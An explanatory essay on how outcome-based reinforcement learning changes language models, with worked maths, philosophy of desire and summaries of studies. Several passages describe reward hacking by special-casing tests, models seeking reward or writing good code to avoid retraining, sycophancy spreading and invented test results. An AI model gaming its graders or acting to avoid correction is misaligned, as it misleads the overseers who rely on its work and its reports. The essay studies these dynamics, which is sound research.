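# Whether outcome-based reinforcement learning turns text prediction into action selection

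## Predicting text, choosing actions and what would separate them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Developers usually train one in two stages. First the network learns to predict how existing text continues. Then it writes its own text, and the developers reinforce whatever led to good results, such as a program that ran, a correct answer or a reader's approval. This second stage is reinforcement learning, and it is called outcome-based when the score depends on what the output achieved. Engineers commonly call a model trained this way an agent and its outputs actions. It is less clear whether these words fit, because a prediction and an action can consist of exactly the same characters, and a model trained only to predict text can imitate someone acting very well.

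### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris", a little on "located" and next to none on "seventeen". The model learns these probabilities through next-token prediction. Developers run real text through the network and, at each position, slightly adjust the weights (the numbers that fix the network's behaviour) to make the token that actually came next more probable. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this over a very large body of text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the result as an approximation to the distribution of language given its context, which is quite different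 from a table of stored replies.

To generate text from these probabilities, a program picks one token, either the most likely one or a weighted random draw, in a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back into the model, and repeats. During pretraining, all of the model's input comes from real text, but during generation a growing share of it is the model's own output, including any mistakes.

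Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) illustrates how imitation can fail. Around 2009, the computer scientist Stephane Ross trained a network to imitate his play in a kart-racing game. Ross drove well, so the recordings held few examples of a kart near the edge of the road. When the network drifted there, it made more mistakes and soon drove off the track. According to the article, errors compounded in the same way in early chatbots that grew erratic over long conversations. The training had scored each prediction against the record without accounting for the consequences of a wrong one.

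A model fresh from pretraining also tends not to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, received the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush and then continued with governors, executive orders and scraps of web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Part of this change comes from instruction tuning, which is still next-token prediction, only on selected examples of questions with good answers, so a helpful manner is poor evidence that a model is doing anything beyond prediction.

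### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the system produces an output in some situation, and a grader assigns that output a number, called the reward. Training then makes outputs that earned high rewards more likely in similar situations, so nobody has to supply the right answer. An episode is one complete attempt, from prompt to final score. The policy is the rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation.

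Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the available actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The system starts by switching at random and learns by trial and error to heat the room when it is cold. With a language model, the situation is a prompt, the policy is the model itself, and the action is usually the whole reply, which receives a single score. "Action" is a technical term here, and an engineer can use it without taking a view about agency.

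Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, identifies two differences between reinforcement learning and learning from labelled examples. First, a label specifies the correct output, while a reward only measures how well things went. Second, a learner's outputs don't affect which labelled example comes next, but in reinforcement learning they help determine the next situation, so an output that brings no immediate reward can still earn credit for what it made possible.

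Human approval is one of three main sources of reward for language models. People compare pairs of replies and choose the better one, but they cannot read the millions of replies that training requires. Developers therefore train a second network, a reward model, to predict those choices, and use its score as the reward. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in 2022, and then ChatGPT. Anthropic's Constitutional AI relies even less on human readers. People write a list of principles, and a judge model checks replies against it. Lambert points out that in standard training on human feedback, prompts come from a fixed set and a reply does not change the next prompt. A reply is therefore rewarded only for its effect on a reader, usually a simulated one.

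Automatic checks are the next source. Software can compare a mathematics answer with the known solution, or run a program against unit tests, which call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous with its R1 model in January 2025. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million hours used to pretrain its base model. That share has grown a good deal in later models.

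The remaining source is success in a task with tools. Here the model's output includes commands, a surrounding program executes them, and the results join the text that the model reads next. *QUEST* (2026) trains a research agent in this way and scores its finished answer by the formula

R = 0.75 · s_rubric + 0.25 · s_fact · s_rubric

where s_rubric measures how well the answer meets a list of requirements and s_fact how well its citations hold up, both between 0 and 1. An answer with 0.8 on the requirements and 0.5 on the citations earns 0.7. An answer that fails the task altogether earns nothing, however good its citations.

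*Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) trains an agent that works through a computer's command line, and assigns reward to each attempt as a whole. The reward includes a penalty for answering a question about a video without using any video tool. The grader detects this by searching the agent's commands for the tools' names, so a command that contained the right name but did nothing useful would presumably escape the penalty, a kind of gap that is common in graders.

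Connecting a model to tools changes what it can do, even without training on reward. Lin observes that the loop of commands and results can act as a controller that makes decisions, although every step is still next-token prediction. GeneGPT, which linked the coding model Codex to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) objects to the word "just" for a different reason, which is that users see these models as tellers of jokes and sources of advice. Both points are fair, but neither is about reward, because a model can have useful effects without being trained on those effects.

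In 2023, two projects, BabyAGI and AutoGPT, put the model GPT-4 in such a loop. According to Understanding AI, it drew up sensible task lists but then lost track of what it was doing. Systems that could reliably finish long assignments appeared in the second half of 2024, as companies moved more of their training budgets into the stages after pretraining. The timing suggests that this later training may have helped, though models were also improving in other ways.

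### Two ways for an output to be wrong

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If the man's purchases do not match his own list, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance" (quoted in Sobel and Copp, 2001, *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*). If the purchases do not match the detective's list, that list is wrong. *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (Thompson, 1998) explains that the detective corrects the mismatch by changing his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

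A model in pretraining is in the detective's position, because the text already exists and a prediction that doesn't match it is wrong. A model whose code has to pass tests is in the shopper's position, or at least its trainers hold it to the shopper's standard, under which an attempt fails if it doesn't make the world match its aim. Training changes the model's weights in both cases, whether after a bad prediction or a failed test. But in pretraining the output has to match an existing text, while under outcome-based reward it has to bring about a result.

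It is harder to say which direction of fit a state inside a system has. Michael Smith proposed that a belief that p tends to disappear when its holder has a perception that not-p, while a desire that p tends to persist and to dispose its holder to bring p about. Sobel and Copp reply that if the "perception" is already a belief, the account is circular. If it is a mere appearance, the account is wrong in some cases. For example, a driver who sees the familiar shimmer of a puddle on a hot road still believes that the road is dry. So the distinction sorts the clear cases well enough, but nobody has turned it into a test that could be applied to a network.

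The action-based theory of desire offers a more usable standard. It holds that to want p is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring about p if one's beliefs were true. Someone who wants tea, and believes that it is in the left-hand cupboard, opens that cupboard even if the tea is somewhere else. This formulation is Robert Stalnaker's, and Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, treats the general view as the default among philosophers. Without the reference to beliefs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains, a woman with a tendency to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Some cases remain awkward even with it, such as the tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault and, out of nerves, serves that way. Some philosophers respond by requiring that the state have the function of producing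 the action, rather than just a disposition to produce it.

The theory doesn't mention brains or feelings, so it matters a great deal whether a model's outputs are actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, take "act" to include verbal behaviour and conclude that on views like Stalnaker's even a simple reinforcement learning system could have beliefs. They argue that language agents, which combine a language model with stored memories and plans, also have desires and perhaps a welfare that can go better or worse. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) finds that nearly every theory of belief and desire appeals to internal representations, dispositions to act, or both. But if an output is only an estimate of how a text continues, its effects are no sign of a disposition to bring them about. A storm forecast may empty the beaches even though the forecasting program has no desire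 to keep people indoors. Lin would reserve words like "desire" for carefully specified functional roles, in which case the dispute is about whether reward training creates such roles.

### One function and three claims

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. It cannot see the tests. After it submits its code, a program runs the function on twelve lists, and the reward is 1 if every result is right and 0 otherwise. The developers want a function that works on any list, but the reward depends only on those twelve.

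The gap leaves room for reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. If the test file were readable, the model could earn full reward with a useless function that recognises the twelve lists and returns a stored answer for each, which is known as special-casing the tests. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tests current coding models for reward hacking on 20 tasks that are hard enough to provoke it, drawn from large software projects such as Linux. Every model gets the same tools and instructions, so that differences in behaviour reflect differences in training.

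A median function that actually computes the median, on the other hand, reveals very little about the model that wrote it. Public code contains many such functions, and a model with only pretraining might produce the same lines. Three claims about the model are easy to confuse.

The weakest claim is that the training signal depends on the effects of the model's output. In the example, this is true by construction because the grader has to run the code to compute the reward. Anyone can confirm it from the training program without examining the model.

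A stronger claim is that the resulting dispositions track effects, meaning that the model would write something different if the effects of its code, or its beliefs about them, were different. The model can't see hidden tests, so a difference in them can affect what it writes only through the prompt, a tool's reply or something it has learned. For example, if the prompt mentions that the tests expect the lower of the two middle values for lists of even length, instead of their average, a model with an effect-tracking disposition changes its code to match.

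The way the reward works does not imply that the model will do this. Training may only have strengthened habits that passed tests, such as sorting the list first and averaging the middle pair, and the model could keep following them even when the prompt makes it plain that they will fail. A purely pretrained model might also change its code, because a programmer who read that note would, and the model predicts what programmers write. Attributing the disposition to reward training therefore requires comparing the model before and after that training.

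The strongest claim is that the model represents the effects, or the grader, and acts on that representation. Some internal state would have to represent what the tests will check and influence which code the model writes. A model can track effects without such a state. Suppose a model can run its drafts and has learned only to rewrite whichever line an error message names. Its final code depends on what its drafts did, but the model need not represent the upcoming tests or whoever scores the code. Similarly, Lambert's thermostat switches differently in a different room but contains no representation of the reward that shaped it. The claim also requires the model to act on what it represents. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of unit tests, so a model may well represent how a grader works without using that representation when it writes the function.

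The difference also matters in practice. A model with only rewarded habits should special-case tests mainly in situations like those where doing so was rewarded in training, but one that works out what its grader checks and writes code to pass those checks could special-case them even with a grader unlike any it had encountered.

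## How a reward for effects changes a model's weights

Reward affects a model only by changing its weights. Understanding the rule that computes each change helps in judging whether training produces a set of rewarded habits or something that represents the grader. The rule is short, and it is more like the pretraining rule than one might expect from the words "prediction" and "reward".

### Two learning rules

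Both rules rely on a gradient. The gradient of a quantity that depends on the weights lists, for each weight, how fast the quantity would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its entry, so that the quantity rises a little.

In pretraining, the quantity is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Engineers call its negative the loss and speak of pushing the loss down, which comes to the same thing. At each position in the text:

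change in weights = η · ∇ log p(actual next token | text so far)

Here ∇ stands for the gradient and η for the step size, a small number that the engineers choose.

In reinforcement learning, there is no actual next token to compare with. The model writes an output a in reply to a prompt x, the grader returns a reward R, and the training program applies a rule called the policy gradient:

change in weights = η · (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | x)

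Here π(a | x) is the probability the policy gave its output, and b is a baseline, roughly the reward the model usually receives on such a prompt. The update makes an output more probable if its reward is above b and less probable if it is below.

The rule comes from differentiating the average reward with respect to the weights. The average reward is the sum of π(a | x) · R(a) over all possible outputs. Only π depends on the weights, and its gradient equals π · ∇ log π. The gradient of the average reward is therefore the average of R · ∇ log π over outputs that the model itself produces, and a program can estimate it by sampling some outputs and scoring them. Subtracting the baseline from R doesn't change this average. The probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log π is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a constant baseline. A good baseline makes the estimate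 much less noisy.

In this derivation, R(a) is only a number. The training program never calculates how the test result would change if one character of the code changed, and it couldn't, because a test suite that returns 0 or 1 has no usable gradient. Lists, medians and tests affect the update only through R. If an engineer replaced the grader with a table that returned the same scores, the final weights would be the same.

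The model doesn't need to observe its reward either. Usually the reward doesn't appear in the text the model reads, because the training program computes it after the model has finished writing and uses it to scale the gradient. A model with tools may read test results while it works, but those results are input like any other text, and the update would work the same way without them.

### One score for every token

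The baseline has to come from somewhere. A popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes it from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a university lecture, gives a typical recipe for mathematics, code and logic. The model writes 16 to 64 answers to each problem, a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the program computes for each answer

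advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

which takes the place of R − b. Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at the median function and two of them pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. With a single pass among the eight, that attempt would get 2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing. Engineers therefore look for problems that the model solves some of the time.

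The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient splits into one term per token, and the program multiplies every term by the attempt's advantage. If a passing attempt opens with a needless comment, the comment gets as much credit as the line that sorts the list. Within a single attempt, this method doesn't try to work out which steps deserve credit for the outcome, a problem researchers call credit assignment. Instead, it relies on averaging over many attempts. The comment appears about as often in failures as in successes, so the updates to its probability roughly cancel, while the sorting line appears mostly in successes, so it becomes more likely on balance.

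Although the scheme is crude, it can make a token more probable because of what that token makes possible later. Suppose a model with tools sometimes runs its draft on a list of even length before submitting it. The command to run the draft doesn't fix anything by itself, but attempts that include it pass more often, so the command becomes more probable. Training can therefore respond to an output's instrumental value, which is its worth as a step towards later success.

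Even when every token gets equal credit, reinforcement learning changes some tokens more than others. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* found that it mainly alters a small set of critical tokens. These shift how often a model uses each pattern of reasoning, while each pattern's success rate stays fairly stable. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the useful changes to the weights are concentrated too. A network stores its weights in large tables, and most of the improvement in reasoning came from the rank-1 part of the change to each table, which one column and one row of numbers can describe completely.

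### Two ways to write a median

A small example shows how much the two rules differ. Suppose a model can complete the median function in only two ways. For lists of even length, completion A returns the lower of the two middle values and completion B returns their average. The model writes A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The network gives each completion a score called a logit, and the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. As A's logit increases relative to B's, the log-probability of A rises at a rate of 0.8 and that of B falls at a rate of 0.2.

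If A makes up 20% of the median functions in the corpus, the average prediction gradient on the logit difference is

0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0

The model already matches the corpus, so further pretraining leaves it where it is, whether or not A is any use to anyone.

Now suppose that hidden tests expect the lower middle value, so that A earns 1 and B earns 0. The model samples its own outputs, and the average reward gradient is

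0.2 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 × 0 = 0.16

With a step size of 1, a single update raises the probability of A from 0.2 to about 0.227. Subtracting a baseline of 0.2 from the reward doesn't change the average gradient. Each A contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, each B contributes (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04, and the average is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, as before. If the tests instead require the average of the middle values, only B passes and the gradient becomes −0.16. The prompt, the corpus and both completions are unchanged, and the prediction gradient is still zero.

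For any starting probability p of writing A, the reward gradient is

p · (1 − p) · (reward of A − reward of B)

Prediction training settles when the model's probabilities match the corpus. Reward training keeps raising the probability of A until A is nearly certain, unless developers add a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. The formula also shows that reward has little effect on outputs the model rarely produces. At p = 0.001 the gradient is only about 0.001, because the model hardly ever writes A and so is hardly ever rewarded for it. Prediction training on a corpus that consisted entirely of A would give the same model a gradient of 0.999. Labelled text can teach a model something it would never have written, but reward can reinforce an output only after the model has tried it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends this point from outputs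 to motivations, since a model's exploration determines which motivations the reward evaluates.

Starting probabilities affect training even when two outputs get the same reward. Suppose A comes in two versions, one with probability 0.15 and the other with 0.05, and both pass. The gradient on each version's logit is its probability times the amount by which its reward of 1 exceeds the average of 0.2. That gives 0.12 for the common version and 0.04 for the rare one, so the gap between them widens. The research group Geodesic calls this kind of pattern rich-get-richer dynamics in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*.

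### Imitating its own successes

With rewards of 0 or 1 and no baseline, the policy gradient multiplies a failed attempt's gradient by 0, so that attempt changes nothing. It multiplies a successful attempt's gradient by 1, which leaves η · ∇ log π(a | x), the pretraining rule applied to text that the model wrote. An engineer could get the same update by having the model write a hundred median functions, deleting those that fail the tests and running ordinary next-token prediction on the rest. In the example, about 20 would survive, all of them A. Each contributes 0.8, so the average over the hundred attempts is 20 × 0.8 / 100 = 0.16.

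Imitation and reinforcement learning therefore differ in where the data come from. People wrote the pretraining corpus beforehand, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes the data, the grader determines how much each piece counts, and the updated model writes the next batch. In the example, about 23 of the next hundred functions would be A. An engineer who kept training on the original 20 would be imitating a fixed set of texts, and the updates would match the policy gradient only at the first step.

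Practical methods differ from this simple case in two ways. A baseline gives failed attempts a negative weight, so the model also learns by making them less likely, and dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. *The path not taken* reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards changes a model's weights differently from supervised fine-tuning, which is further next-token training on chosen examples. Fine-tuning targets the principal weights, roughly those that account for most of what a table of weights does, while the reinforcement learning updates look sparse and largely preserve the table's main directions. This is compatible with the equivalence, which requires the model's own text, because fine-tuning normally uses text from another source.

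*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* rejects the view that reinforcement learning is basically fine-tuning with a reward signal. Its main evidence is that under enough pressure a model's written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful to how the model reached its answer. Imitating people would not explain this change, but repeatedly training a model to imitate its own successes could. If a garbled line of reasoning happens to come before a correct answer, it is kept for training, and the model starts the next round slightly more likely to write such lines.

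So we can't tell from the form of the update whether the model's outputs count as actions. Anyone who thinks next-token training can only produce predictions has to explain why the same step on the same text would produce something else when it is called reinforcement learning. But filtering the model's outputs by reward adds information that no ordinary corpus contains, namely which of those outputs worked.

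### What the filter selects

Suppose 90% of A completions and 50% of B completions contain an explanatory comment, and the tests ignore comments. The update described above raises the share of the model's functions that have a comment from 58% to about 59.1%, only because A has become more common.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the general formula. A trait is any property of a prompt and its output that one can score with a number s. Let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of an output. In the example, ω is about 1.13 for A and 0.97 for B. Then

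change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + average of (ω · change in s)

The first term is the covariance between the trait and the reweighting, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait gain probability. The second term covers changes in the same output's score, and it is zero for a trait that can be read off the text. Biologists know this formula as the Price equation, which describes how a trait's average changes from one generation to the next.

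Since the update raises the probability of outputs that earned high reward, a trait that correlates with reward in the sampled outputs tends to spread. The exact formula uses the reweighting of outputs rather than their reward, because changing shared weights for one output also shifts the probabilities of others. Soubki and colleagues first checked the simple case, using a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each and a trait that correlated with an action's quality but was not part of the reward. Over repeated GRPO updates, the trait rose where the correlation was positive, fell where it was negative, and could not spread where no action had it.

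They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested a certain option, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, they used 512 test questions, each with two different wrong hints, and compared how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint named it and when the hint named another. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint.

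In the table, the trait merely accompanied good actions, but in the arithmetic task following the hint was itself a way to earn reward, since a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. The formula applies equally to both because a covariance carries no information about causes. The formula is also true by definition, so the close match that Soubki and colleagues report between formula and measurement confirms that one can estimate its terms from samples. The formula doesn't predict a training run, because calculating ω requires the updated model.

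A trait is harder to track if it is a pattern of activity inside the network, because an update may change which pattern represents a given concept. The second term is then no longer zero. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by training only the layers after the one they measured. Anyone who wants to know whether a motivation has spread during a full training run has to deal with this problem.

### Reward and the model's goals

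In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained model need not have reward as its goal. Under the update rule, reward scales the gradient of the model's output, and that gradient strengthens whatever inside the network made the output likely. If thoughts about a grader played no part in producing the output, the update does not strengthen them. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical model of the process, describes the limiting case of a model that has memorised a good action for every training situation and earns full reward without any concept of reward.

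In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, Turner attributes part of the confusion to vocabulary. Turner prefers "reinforcement" to "reward", because "reward" suggests something pleasant that the system will pursue. Turner also prefers "policy" to "agent", because researchers were already calling trained policies agents by 1995, well before anyone could have studied what deep learning produces. Turner adds that an update that reinforces one behaviour in one situation generally also affects how the network generalises everywhere.

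One reader replied that sparse reward makes a real difference. Pretraining scores every token, so if an internal goal pushes the model's outputs beyond what the text supports, other examples soon correct it. A pass or fail at the end of a long attempt constrains the model's internal arrangement much less. And because success takes many coordinated steps, training should favour arrangements that represent distant goals. This is a good reason to expect goals of some kind, but the goal could just as well be working code as a high score. Another reader objected that engineers design reinforcement learning systems to seek reward. That is true of the engineers' purpose, but it doesn't establish what the training produces. Turner leans towards the view that reinforcement learning combines abilities from pretraining to pursue goals, but regards most of the evidence as weak.

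Turner claims only that reward need not become a goal, so it may sometimes become one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with its grader as training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

### Which motivations do well

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) use selection to predict which motivations a model will end up with. According to the summary of their behavioral selection model in *Physics of RL*, a pattern of thought that correlates with high reward becomes more common during training. "Motivation" here can mean a high-level internal feature that sits between what the model reads and its choice of individual tokens, and it need not involve any feeling.

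Several motivations can do equally well by this standard. One model might write the median function so that the user gets working code, and another so that the tests pass. A third might have an unrelated goal and write good code so that its developers don't retrain it. When the tests are accurate, all three produce the same function and earn the same reward. When the tests contain a mistake that the models can guess, only the first loses reward, so an imperfect grader favours motivations that refer to grading. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up essay, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once a model is in use. It also concedes that the account leaves out how a model's motivations might change through its own reflection, so the account can at most describe the pressure that training applies.

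The two-completion formula gives the strength of that pressure if A now stands for attempts in which the model reasons about its grader and B for all other attempts. Suppose the model reasons about the grader in 1% of attempts, and passes the tests 60% of the time when it does and 50% when it doesn't. The gradient in favour of such reasoning is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.001. If the model's ordinary skill improves to 60% before the reasoning has spread, the gradient drops to zero. On a single kind of task, then, reward-seeking has to spread before ordinary skill removes its advantage, and it spreads slowly at first because it is rare.

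*Physics of RL* shows how training on a variety of tasks could change the result. In its model, an attempt either reasons about reward or doesn't, and each approach succeeds more often with practice. Practice in one environment, meaning one kind of task with its own grader, also carries over to others to some extent. Suppose developers can run 10,000 attempts. In a single environment, a trick that works only there could be practiced in all 10,000. If the attempts are split evenly across a hundred environments, each local trick can be practiced at most 100 times, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be practiced 10,000 times. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to become dominant. When initial rarity and number of environments are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it does and doesn't become dominant is roughly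 a straight line.

*Physics of RL* itself describes some of these assumptions as unrealistic. For instance, its model assumes that ordinary improvement at a task does nothing for attempts that reason about reward. Checking such a model requires measurements from actual training. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues propose a way to make them. They study why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies those pressures, and they tested it on several models and training methods. They aim to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative, and to let developers address the root cause of a misaligned trait.

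The prediction that variety favours reward-seeking holds only if reasoning about the grader raises the success rate on average and carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skill does. Readers of *Physics of RL* questioned both conditions. If a model can exploit its knowledge of the grader only once it can do the task, reasoning about the grader may not help enough to justify the effort. Some ordinary skills also carry over very well. Arithmetic, for example, is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with reward, so varied training should favour it too. How much variety favours reward-seeking will depend on how much reasoning about the grader still raises the success rate once a model is good at such general skills.

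## Whether reward only reweights what the model already predicts

A sceptic can accept the full account of how reward changes a model's weights and still hold that the trained model only predicts text. On this view, pretraining supplies a set of probabilities, and reward training raises some and lowers others without adding anything of a different kind. A proof about one common form of training seems to support the sceptic.

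### A penalty for drifting

When developers train a model on human approval, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Call the starting model π0 and the trained one π. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π, π0)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Here it is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over the outputs y that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. Developers choose β, which sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given amount of divergence.

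The policy that does best on this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for y and Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β · log Z, and substitute it into the objective. The terms with π0 cancel, leaving β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it costs nothing exactly when π equals π*.

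Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales. Here the pretrained model is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) serves as the likelihood. They conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, and models trained that way become repetitive and less fluent. Other methods move a model towards a target distribution without maximising reward and work about as well, so the good results seem to come from the target distribution.

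Suppose the tests for the median function contain a mistake, so that every honest solution fails. The pretrained model can read the test file, and it special-cases the tests in 1% of its attempts. Those attempts earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. With β at 0.2, the formula multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(5), or about 148. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 148 to 99, so the probability of cheating rises from 1% to about 60%. With β at 1, it would reach only 2.7%, and with β at 0.1 it would reach 99.6%. If the model had started by cheating once in a million attempts, a β of 0.2 would raise the probability to only about 0.015%.

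The combined probability of the honest solutions falls from 99% to 40%, but they keep their proportions, so one that was twice as likely as another still is. The formula only changes the probabilities of outputs the pretrained model could already produce, including the cheating solution, which reward made more likely.

### Authors that reward picks out

Pretraining text comes from many authors, and predicting how a text continues often depends on working out what sort of person is writing it. Some researchers therefore describe a pretrained model as a simulator, and the authors it imitates as characters or personas. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses Korbak and colleagues' result to treat reward training as a way of conditioning such a predictor, much as a prompt does. With a weak penalty, the reward acts as near-certain evidence, and with a strong one, the model updates only modestly.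 On this reading, the trained model is still a simulator, and reward has narrowed the range of characters it is likely to play.

In the median example, suppose the pretrained model gives a 2% probability to the author being a corner-cutter, who special-cases the tests half the time, and 98% to a careful programmer, who never does. Cheating then has the same 1% starting probability as before. The update raises the probability of the corner-cutter from 2% to about 60%. A model that carried this over to its other work might skip error handling or invent test results, although nobody had rewarded either.

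The formula doesn't predict that, because it applies to each prompt separately. An update on the median function implies nothing about what the model will write for a different request. The persona reading adds the claim that many prompts share one representation of the author in the network, and that reward shifts it. That claim could be true of some models and false of others.

This reading also may not help the sceptic. If the character chooses its words for their effects, then the system that produces those words is disposed to produce them according to their effects. Someone deciding whether to give the model access to a server will get the same commands even if the goals are attributed only to the character and not to the simulator.

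### New abilities or easier access to old ones

If reward only reweights what the model already predicts, a trained model should be able to do only what its base model (the model before reward training) could do with enough tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems, kept 821 others for testing, and compared the model with its base at several points. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

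| Model | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | Test problems, 1 try | Test problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model was far better on a single try, but the base model was better when each had 256 tries. Other models showed the same crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one comparison on 30 problems from a school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. Lucky guesses don't explain the base model's higher scores, because when Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems, they found at least one sound solution for 24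 of the 25 problems the base model had solved. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written solutions raised its score at every number of tries.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared which problems models solved before and after reward training. One model with unusually long reward training solved 48 problems that its base had never solved, but failed to solve 175 that its base had. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first version of that model succeeded 96% of the time on one try, against 12% for the base, but both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. Wu and colleagues caution that claiming an ability was "already there" is meaningless without a limit on the number of tries, because a language model normally gives every token some probability above zero, so a pretrained model could in principle write any text.

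The choice of limit also affects the result. A model with chance p of solving a problem on each try has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once in k tries. If p is one in eight, the model will fail all 256 tries about once in 10^15. More practice on that problem can't noticeably raise the model's 256-try score on it, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model attempts on other problems. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that most of standard training is practice of this kind. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through their training problems, the one-try score on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-try score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

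After the same runs, the trained model also solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its 256-try score on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Those updates had no successes to imitate and could only make the sampled failures less likely. This is evidence that training can widen the range of problems a model solves, but it doesn't show that the base model couldn't have produced the same solutions, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 in a row.

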